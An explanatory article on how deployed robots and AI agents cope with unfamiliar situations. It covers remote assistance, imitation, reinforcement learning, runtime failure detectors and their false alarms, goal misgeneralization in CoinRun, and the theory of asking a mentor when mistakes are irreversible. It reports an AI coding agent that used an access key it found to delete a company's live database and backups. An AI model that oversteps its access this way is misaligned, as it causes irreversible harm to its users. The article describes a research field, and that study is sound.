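# How deployed AI agents can learn to respond to unfamiliar situations: asking people, imitation, trial and error, and transfer

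## What can an agent do when it meets a situation it was not prepared for?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car, or a software assistant that can run commands on a company's computers. A deployed agent is one at work in the real world rather than in training or testing. Sooner or later it meets a situation that its training did not cover. It can then learn what to do in four main ways: asking a person, copying what people do, trying an action and observing the result, or reusing what it learned in simulation or in familiar places. Each way works only under some conditions. Failures matter most for machines that move, because some physical mistakes are irreversible.

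### Policies, rewards and the limits of training

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these values until the network's actions are good enough for the job. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment. The agent's sensors may show only part of it, as when a parked van hides a cyclist. The *reward* is a number that scores how well things went.

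Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, use these terms in a typical way. They worked with 16 two-armed robots on tasks such as restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea. The state combines the robot's observation with a written instruction, such as "Make Tea", and an action is a short run of movements that the robot completes before choosing again. The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Brewing tea takes three to five minutes, so the learning method has to infer which of many movements helped from a single number at the end.

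Agents are trained on a limited set of situations and meet others in use. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that baby goats confused the sidewalk robots of Serve Robotics, an American delivery company, and that the robots struggled with a move from Los Angeles to Miami Beach. Weather causes some of the shift. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (2026), by Serve's head of safety, Streeter, mentions snow and ice in Chicago and afternoon thunderstorms in Miami.

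More training data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Wang and colleagues write that deployment is "not a fixed test distribution", because robots keep arriving in new homes and stores with new objects in them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel situations. When a robot works well, companies also send it to more places, which exposes it to more unfamiliar situations. In Seoul, Woowa Brothers began delivering from one store with four robots in February 2025. It has since widened the delivery radius from 1.5 to about 2.5 kilometers and is now looking at having robots use elevators and deliver to apartment doorsteps, according to Lee (2026) in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The 99.2 percent is a share of distance, and the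 robots drive more than 7,000 kilometers a month on their own. If that share holds from month to month, a person is involved in at least another 56 kilometers a month.

Engineers can also restrict where an agent works. The conditions they designed it for are its *operational design domain*, a term from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driverless vehicles. A domain might be one neighborhood, in daylight, in dry weather. The agent can still meet surprises inside its domain, such as unannounced road construction, which is one of the standard's own examples. If its policy is a neural network, it will still return an action, because a neural network does so for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training. That action may be sensible or absurd.

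### A delivery robot at a dark traffic light

*Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* contrasts cleaning robots, which mostly work in closed and fairly predictable spaces, with delivery robots, which have to deal with pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Suppose a delivery robot about two feet tall, carrying someone's dinner, reaches a crossing where the traffic light is dark. Its training included many red and green lights but no dark ones. Nobody wrote a rule for this case either, though a programmer who foresaw it could have. Waymo wrote one for its driverless cars, which treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

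The robot can ask for help by sending its camera images to an operator, who looks at the road and tells it to go or to wait. The driverless vehicle industry calls this *remote assistance*, meaning that a distant person supplies information or advice while the vehicle still does all the driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag. Theorists call the person who answers a *mentor*. The answer may take a while, since in Seoul one operator now oversees more than 20 robots. Unless the system stores the answer and uses it later, the robot has not learned from it and will have to ask again at the next dark light.

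A robot waiting to cross a street can copy pedestrians by crossing with them when a gap opens in the traffic. More often, engineers train the robot's policy in advance to reproduce recorded human actions, called *demonstrations*. This method is known as *imitation learning*. But a pedestrian can break into a run, and drivers will notice an adult sooner than a robot two feet tall, so a gap long enough for a pedestrian may be too short for the robot.

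The robot can try to cross. It rolls out, observes the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the action if the reward was good. This kind of training is called *reinforcement learning*, and trying actions to see what happens is called *exploration*. The robot gets information only after it has taken the risk. If it gets across unharmed, it learns only that no car hit it this time, not whether the chance of a collision was one in ten or one in a million. Plaut and colleagues build this limit into their mathematical model and point out that an agent that learns only from its own attempts cannot tell a harmless untried action from a disastrous one.

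The robot can also rely on practice elsewhere, which researchers call *transfer*. Engineers may have run it through thousands of simulated crossings with dead signals, or it may have often crossed side streets that have no signal, and the same behavior may work here. Woowa Brothers tests its robots' driving on virtual roads before sending them outside, and says this shortened outdoor testing by 40 percent (류, 2026, *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*, in Korean). How much simulated practice helps at the dark light depends on whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

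### Stopping

The robot can also stay on the sidewalk. The delivery company Starship states this rule on its customer help page, *What can we help you with?*: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." Companies generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure, too (Fortune, 2025). Stopping is a *fallback*, something the agent does in place of its task. The robot learns nothing about dark traffic lights by stopping, but it gives an operator time to answer or the power time to come back.

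The state that a fallback aims for is called the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or an automated system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. For a robot or vehicle, this amounts to the safest state it can reach unaided. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop, so it may halt in its lane, pull out of traffic, or drive itself back to a depot. According to the British standards body's *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2023), the form depends heavily on the operational design domain, and a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) has since provided a taxonomy of stopped conditions.

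Some risk remains even when it is "minimal", and it can fall on other people. The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship's robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a curb ramp, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. The robots apparently waited in the ramp for their chance to cross, and a robot at a dark traffic light might wait there too. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Serve's explanation that a system meant to yield to pedestrians had instead made the robot get in the man's way.

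Stopping is therefore an action with consequences, which depend on where and when the agent stops. If it stops next to the ramp, someone's dinner gets cold, but stopping halfway across the road could be the worst choice available.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An *irreversible action* causes harm that no later action can repair, such as when a robot seriously injures a cyclist in a collision or a heavy robot falls on a child. Broken objects are a milder case. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes two delivery robots that crashed into glass bus shelters on March 22 and 24 of the same year. Three sensors failed at once on the first robot. The second had a human operator, who decided to go through the shelter to get around a post, so human involvement does not guarantee safety. A repair crew can replace the glass, but a splinter could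 injure a passer-by's eye in a way that replacing the glass would not fix.

Whether harm is irreversible depends on what people can repair, who can do it, and how much effort or money it takes. A robot that tips over and cannot right itself is permanently stuck without help, but a passerby could set it upright in seconds.

A software accident from April 2026 shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access key on the user's machine and sent a delete command directly to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion,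 but the route the agent used allowed no time to undo it and also made the backups look unavailable, according to Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes early messages from the host, Railway, indicating that it could not recover anything. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it says that the customer now has all the data back. The host could therefore reverse a deletion that neither the agent nor its owner could, though the backups could not undo the outage. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the route that the agent had used, so the same command is now reversible without any change to the agent.

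Trial and error depends on mistakes being repaired more than it may seem to. Plaut and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning theory usually assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that something resets the agent before each new attempt. In a robotics laboratory, a person often does this by putting the objects back on the table, but nobody can undo a collision at a road crossing.

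### Learning on one machine and across a fleet

"Learning" can mean that the robot at the curb changes its own behavior within minutes. It can also mean that engineers add a record of the incident to the training data for a model they later send to every robot they operate.

Most recent work on quick adaptation concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the network's parameters fixed, and the robot chooses its actions using a stored memory of earlier interactions and their rewards. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the policy while the robot works. It scores the robot's progress at every step, so the robot gets feedback before the task ends.

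*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that an update to a robot's policy can change its next actions before anyone knows whether the update is good. The method keeps each proposed change separate from the policy in control, checks it against what the robot observes next, and adopts it only if those observations support it. That makes sense for a robot arm at a table, but waiting for the next observation could be unsafe at a road crossing, where a car may be coming.

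Fleet learning is slower but can draw on far more evidence. In its simplest form, robots share a map. Woowa Brothers updates its navigation maps with the construction work and road conditions that its robots record on their rounds. *Scaling physical AI for sidewalk autonomy*, from the delivery company Coco Robotics, goes further and describes work on algorithms that turn each operator's intervention into training data for the fleet. Wang and colleagues pooled the successes, failures and human corrections from their 16 robots, retrained one shared policy on them, and sent it back to the robots. The policy averaged 95 percent success over eight tasks, typically after only a few hours of real-world interaction.

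The largest of these experiments, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots and an unusual method of learning from failure. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its observations from just before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The shared policy then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments, and is never trained to imitate the failed actions. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent in trials on robots that had contributed no training data.

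This method needed people to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, and at least one robot to have already handled the difficult moment. These conditions are easy to meet when packaging phones, but they may not be met at a dark traffic light, because the first robot to reach one has no successful crossing to learn from, and failed attempts are dangerous.

The new model also arrives too late to help the robot that had the problem, and it can spread a mistake to the whole fleet. If a robot crosses a road without looking when no car happens to be coming, and the engineers record that as a success, every robot may learn to do the same. According to Streeter, a team at Serve looks for the root cause of a serious incident and makes any necessary fixes before the robot goes back to work.

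## How can an agent tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

A delivery robot can ask for help at a dark traffic light only if its software detects that the light is unusual. The robot's policy outputs an action whether or not the situation is familiar, so engineers add a detector, a program that computes a score at each step from the robot's observations or from activity inside the policy. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot stops or contacts an operator.

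A difference from the training data does not always matter. New graffiti on a wall changes far more of a robot's camera image than a traffic light that has gone dark, but only the light should change what the robot does. Some detectors measure novelty and others estimate the chance of failure, and much of the difficulty comes from cases where a situation's novelty is a poor guide to its chance of causing failure.

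### What the detectors compute

One method compares what the robot observes now with what it has observed before. The detector compares *features*, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from an image before producing its answer. Comparing pixels works poorly because a passing cloud alters every one. Engineers store the features of past observations, and the detector measures how far the new features are from the nearest stored ones. A variant called Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and uses a new input's distance from that point as the unfamiliarity score. Random network distillation needs no stored examples while it runs. It trains one network on familiar data to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose random parameters stay fixed. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar data because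 the first network was not trained on such data.

Distance-based detection works well for inputs that look nothing like the training data and less well for those close to it, according to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). It also depends on what the features capture. If training never required the network to distinguish a dark traffic light from a lamp post, the two may get similar features, and the dark light will seem familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some of this error is irreducible, because these methods test whether an input produces unusual features, not whether the input itself is unusual. An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), when an instruction named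 objects missing from the scene, detectors that used only the words or only the image did no better than chance, since each was familiar on its own. Detectors that used the combined features did react.

An agent can also estimate how unfamiliar a situation is by measuring how much several networks' answers differ. Engineers train the networks on the same data, changing only their random starting values and the order of the examples. The networks learn to give similar answers in familiar situations, but their answers may differ in situations the training data didn't cover. However, networks that learned the same wrong rule from the data will agree with each other. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) cites an audit by Vakalis of five networks that predict what will follow an action. On task-like data, their disagreement tracked their later errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.678,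 where 1 would be a perfect match. On random data, the correlation was 0.027, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, point out that training and running several large networks also takes a lot of computation. A less demanding method is to draw several actions from one network, which works because many robot policies are partly random and can return different actions for the same image. But widely spread actions don't always mean that the robot is in trouble, since it may be fine to pass an obstacle on either the left or the right. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy, which stays low when the actions fall into a few tight groups and rises when they scatter. A stalled robot is harder to detect, since its policy may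 keep returning the same useless action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds a vision-language model, which answers questions about the robot's video, to catch such stalls.

The signal that takes the least computation is the policy's own confidence. A policy that chooses from a list of actions gives each one a probability, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is low or if the probabilities are nearly even. Because the probabilities always add up to one, they only measure how the listed actions compare with each other, and all of those actions may be bad. A policy can therefore give "go" a probability of 99 percent over "wait" at a traffic light unlike any in its training, even if both are bad choices.

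Engineers can also train a small extra network to predict failure. The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) takes the internal features of a vision-language-action model as input and is trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts. Because it learns from outcomes, it should be less likely to react to graffiti. However, collecting the recordings requires letting the robot fail, which is too dangerous at a road crossing, and the monitor may miss kinds of failure that the recordings don't include. It may also learn the wrong cue. In the simulations in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly.

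*SAFE* compares most of these signals on the same simulated robots. It measures how likely a failed attempt is to get a worse score than a successful one, so guessing would achieve 50 percent. On tasks absent from the monitor's training, two versions of the monitor reached 77 and 78 percent. Distance measures ranged from 58 to 74 percent, and repeated sampling from 62 to 71 percent. Confidence, which applied to only two of the four test setups, ranged from 54 to 62 percent.

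### Tests on robots

Römer and colleagues tested a detector that combines random network distillation with the entropy of the robot's actions. It raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short period. The five tasks, three simulated and two on real robots, included stacking blocks, pushing a chair and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. To provoke failures, they changed the size of the blocks or twisted the rope so that it bent differently. They used 10 to 50 successful attempts per task to set the alarm thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting false alarms.

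The detector caught 91 percent of failures, on average 30 percent of the way through the allotted time, but it also flagged 35 percent of successful attempts. With a threshold set to raise fewer alarms, it flagged only 16 percent of successes, but it caught 72 percent of failures and the average warning came at 47 percent of the allotted time. A competing detector that relied on distance alone flagged about three quarters of the successes. The policies often coped with the changes, and a detector that measures only novelty cannot detect when they do.

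*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer false alarms. The monitor it describes picks out features inside the policy that match concepts a person can name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and tracks when each is active. In simulation, on a vision-language-action model called π0.5, it caught 99 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 3 percent of successes. But half of its alarms came 10 or more steps after the attempt had started to go wrong. That delay may be acceptable when a robot drops a bowl, but not when it has rolled in front of a car.

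The results were weaker on a real arm. In one task, the arm had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. It typically caught a failure two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after things went wrong, so the alarm came near the moment of the mistake. In another task, the arm stacked two cups inside a third. The monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup, but it missed all those that failed on the first because they ended before reaching any state it had learned to associate with failure.

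Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot can do next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved a simulation at regular points and let the robot continue many times from each one. One policy failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures included a point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also run a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, released what it was holding and backed away. All the monitors tested tended to raise the alarm after the last point at which carrying on could still have worked. An alarm at a random moment would usually have been late as well, since that point often came early in the attempt.

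### Why most alarms can be false

Unfamiliar situations are rare in a robot's working day, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of these while raising false alarms on 2 percent of the familiar ones. Those rates are better than those of most of the detectors above, but the detector would still raise about 21 false alarms for every unfamiliar decision it caught.

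Of 100,000 decisions, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 2 percent of the 99,900 familiar decisions, or 1,998 times. The operator therefore receives 2,093 alarms, of which about one in 22 is real.

A detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar decisions would barely improve this ratio. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would help much more, because only about 100 false alarms would remain and about half of all alarms would be real. If an operator oversaw 20 robots, about as many as in Seoul, and each robot made 100 decisions an hour, the original detector would raise about 42 alarms an hour, two of them real.

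Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before it does more harm than good, if each alarm makes the robot stop and start the task again. They measured losses in resets, counting the running time of a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. For one of their policies, stopping a doomed attempt at once saves about 0.23 resets. Interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded loses up to 1.3 resets, because the robot has to start over and may fail. One false alarm can therefore cancel the benefit of nearly six correct ones. This policy succeeded about six times for every failure, so the detector helps only if it interrupts fewer than about one success in 36, or 2.8 percent. Across both policies and different timing assumptions, the limit for an ideal detector was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent.

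None of the real monitors was shown to save anything on these two policies. But the calculation leaves out damage. If a failure can injure someone, preventing it is worth many resets, so a much higher rate of false alarms is acceptable.

A detector's actual false alarm rate may also differ from the one engineers chose. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor modeled on SAFE to flag 5 percent of successes, but it flagged 26.5 percent on new data. Xu and colleagues set thresholds in familiar scenes, then changed the scenes. They crumpled the towel that a robot had to fold and, for a cleaning task, supplied a green towel when training had used only white and gray ones. Most of their detectors performed worse, at times flagging nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. The researchers note that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been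 justified. Even so, engineers measure a detector's error rates in situations they already have data on, and those rates are least reliable in the unfamiliar situations it is meant to detect.

### Confident and wrong

False alarms waste time, but missing an unfamiliar situation can be dangerous, and changing the detection threshold does little to prevent some of these misses. Training teaches a policy to produce the right actions on the training examples. If two rules produce the same actions on all of those examples, nothing in the training favors the right rule, and the policy may learn whichever is easier. It then applies that rule in a new situation where the two disagree. Its confidence may not drop, because the new situation doesn't differ from the training examples in any way that matters to the rule it learned.

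*CofactVLA* (2026) reports that in tests on a real robot, π0.5 completed one simple task every time in a familiar setting but never in a changed one. The paper attributes the failures to memorized visual shortcuts.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a policy can learn the wrong goal and still act skillfully. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin.

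This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skill but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes. It is also harder for an operator to notice, because the agent doesn't get stuck as a clumsy one would and seems to work correctly until it runs past the coin.

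More varied training helps. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. But they knew to vary the coin's position, and engineers often don't know which coincidence in their data a policy relies on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the search for what to vary by favoring training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In simple grid worlds this worked better than choosing levels at random, though not in every case.

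### Asking for help in CoinRun

The agent's wrong goal would matter less if it could ask for help when the coin was in an unusual place. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At every time step it could ask for help, and if it did, the expert, standing in for a human mentor, chose that step's action. Each attempt earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and nothing otherwise.

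The researchers tried five ways of deciding when to ask based on the agent's confidence, such as a low probability for the best action or high entropy over all the actions. They also tried Deep SVDD distance, computed from either the raw image or the agent's internal features. Each method had an adjustable threshold, taken from scores recorded in the training levels. This let the researchers compare methods at the same rate of asking, so that no method could score better just by asking more often.

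The agent did better with any of the five confidence methods than with no help, even when it rarely asked, and the five methods worked about equally well. But it asked mostly after it had missed the coin and reached the wall at the far right, where the coin would have been in training. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only real difference from training.

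Distance computed from the internal features did better than the confidence methods, and the agent asked for help throughout the level. But Trinh and colleagues found no link between these requests and the misplaced coin. Distance computed from the raw image barely beat the confidence methods, possibly because a coin covers so few pixels. Asking at random moments clearly beat the confidence methods and did about as well as the distance methods. The researchers suspect that random asking works because some help arrives before the agent has passed the coin.

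To find out how much better an agent could do, researchers trained two more programs to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels themselves, an advantage no deployed agent could have. Both programs far outperformed every other method and even beat the expert playing alone. The one that received the raw image asked in 11.4 percent of the steps with the coin in view and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal features asked in 6.1 percent of the steps with the coin in view and 13.4 percent of those without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

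Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably do not represent the coin. The agent could earn the reward in training just by going right, so the network did not need to encode anything else. If the features lack information about the coin, no threshold on them can make the agent ask at the right moment.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Confidence beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, unlike in CoinRun, so the better choice seems to depend on the task. As before, programs trained on the test environments usually did better when they received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal state, in 15 of 19 cases.

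Today's robot policies are much larger and start from networks trained on a wide range of images, so they may encode more of their surroundings. Ahmed and colleagues could read every concept they looked for from the internal activity of π0.5, but those concepts concerned the gripper and the objects in the task, which all mattered in training. The coin's position had not mattered in training, and a dark traffic light would not have mattered in the training of a robot that had only encountered working ones.

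Asking for help therefore protects an agent only in situations that its detector recognizes as unfamiliar. If the detector gives the dark light an ordinary score, the robot doesn't send the operator images or ask for help. An operator watching the video could still step in, but could hardly do so for 20 robots at once. Cars move faster, which leaves even less time to step in. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into those zones. Advice from a remote assistant could have kept them out only if it had arrived before they passed the signs.

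## What can be proved about learning when mistakes are permanent?

Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a loading dock by one of two unmarked ramps. One leads to a street where the robot can work for years, and the other ends in a canal that it can't drive out of. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action brings high reward forever, another low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

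No learning method can guarantee success here, however much computing power it has. Two worlds could differ only in which ramp leads to the canal. Before its first move, the robot has the same information in both, so it is equally likely to choose the left ramp in either. If that probability is 70 percent, the robot lands in the canal 70 percent of the time in the world where the canal is on the left. Whatever the probability, the robot fails at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. It could avoid the canal by staying at the dock, but then it would never earn the reward available on the street.

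Learning theorists measure such losses as *regret*, the total reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the total that the agent earned while learning. They usually aim for sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, though the total may still grow. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them, which means that its losses grow in proportion to the time it runs.

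### How standard theory avoids the problem

Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that the agent can always recover or gets regular resets, which rules out the canal. Some researchers instead redefine regret, comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from wherever it has ended up. Every action in the canal is equally bad, so by this measure the robot incurs no further regret once it is there. Engineers can also supply the missing knowledge themselves, for example by giving the agent an exact list of forbidden actions or a policy they know to be safe.

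These guarantees can be misleading outside the worlds they assume. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret across many resettable worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a broader result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent that eventually performs as well as possible in every world it might be in has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the power to destroy itself.

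If a mentor knows the ramps, the robot can avoid a permanent mistake by asking which one to take. The mathematical question is how often the agent has to ask.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

In their paper on avoiding catastrophe by asking for help, Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a crashed vehicle to a serious medical error. At each step, their agent observes a situation *x* and either chooses an action *y* or asks a mentor. The action's payoff μ(*x*, *y*), between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the chance of finishing the run without catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize it.

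Small risks compound over many actions. If each action is 99.9 percent safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 actions is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance, each action has to be about 99.999 percent safe. Adding the payoffs, as ordinary learning theory does, would hide the danger, because 1,000 payoffs of 0.999 add up to 999 out of a possible 1,000.

The agent never observes the payoffs, and its only feedback is the mentor's answer when it asks. Its regret after *T* steps is

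*R* = log ∏ μ(*xₜ*, π(*xₜ*)) − log ∏ μ(*xₜ*, *yₜ*)

Here π is the mentor's policy, *yₜ* is the agent's action at step *t*, and ∏ means multiplying over all the steps. If the mentor's actions would have given a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's actions gave a 90 percent chance, the regret is the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.90, or about 0.095. The regret is zero if the agent is exactly as safe as the mentor.

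Plaut and colleagues subtract the logarithms of the two products, which is stricter than subtracting the products themselves. If even the mentor would almost certainly fail in the long run, the difference between the products goes to zero however badly the agent behaves. They also prove their results for an additive regret, which sums the gaps in payoff step by step. The later paper interprets this sum as the total amount of irreversible damage, which is more useful when a run can include many separate harms.

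For both versions, shrinking average regret isn't enough. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has low average regret, but a single fatal mistake ends the run. The researchers therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero as the planned length of the run, *T*, increases. This is possible even though losses can't be taken back during a run, because the algorithm knows *T* from the start and can use more cautious settings for longer runs.

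### Using one answer in similar situations

An agent in the real world hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. If each answer applied only to the exact situation in which the mentor gave it, the agent would have to ask forever. The researchers therefore assume *local generalization*:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖

Suppose the agent is in situation *x* but does what the mentor would do in another situation, *x′*. Under the condition, this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations, ‖*x* − *x′*‖. The condition doesn't require the two situations to be equally dangerous, because it compares two actions in the same situation.

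Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If a doctor says the spot is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe to ignore too. If *L* were 0.02 per millimeter, reusing the doctor's answer for the larger spot would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

The condition fails if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm and the agent compares spots by size alone. A better encoding, or way of describing the situation in numbers, would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs a reliable way to compute the distance to the nearest relevant past case, but it doesn't need to know *L* or construct the encoding itself.

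### Asking less often can lead to catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, even an agent with a mentor and local generalization must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or, in the worst case, cause a catastrophe with a probability that approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses a world where each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two possible actions. The range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with no pattern across sections in which one is safe. Asking one question tells the agent which action is safe throughout that section, but nothing about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, so the danger changes gradually and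 local generalization holds.

The number of sections is the square root of the number of questions times the number of steps. With a million steps and 10,000 questions, there are 100,000 sections, and the agent asks a question in at most a tenth of them. In the others it can only guess, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. If *L* is 1, each wrong choice has an average chance of one in 400,000 of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 32 percent.

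The agent is less likely to avoid catastrophe in a longer run, even if it asks more questions. Suppose that the number of questions grows as *T* to the power 2/3, which gives the 10,000 above. A run of 100 million steps includes about 215,000 questions, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 8 percent.

### When the agent can learn to stop asking

The mentor's policy in that world is an arbitrary list of answers, while real mentors usually follow some pattern. To prove their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a *policy class*, a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's. They also assume the class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable.

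A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of all rules of the form "cross if the gap in traffic is longer than a certain number of seconds" has a VC dimension of 1. For any one gap, some of these rules give "cross" and others "wait", but for two different gaps, no rule gives "cross" for the shorter and "wait" for the longer. In the difficult world above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

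A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are reasonably spread out, a condition called smoothness. If an adversary can choose each exact situation, the class must also have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. The crossing rules don't meet it, because an adversary can keep choosing a gap longer than any that got "wait" and shorter than any that got "cross", and the agent may guess wrong every time.

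Under either condition, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as *T* grows. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the run, it replaces the policy class with a finite list of candidate policies, at least one of which closely matches the mentor's. All candidates start with the same weight.
2. At each step, it picks a candidate at random, favoring those with more weight, and the candidate proposes an action.
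3. At random moments, it asks the mentor as a spot check. Candidates that would have acted differently from the mentor lose weight, and the algorithm uses one that agrees with the mentor as closely as possible for that step.
4. It then searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, or if there is none, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.
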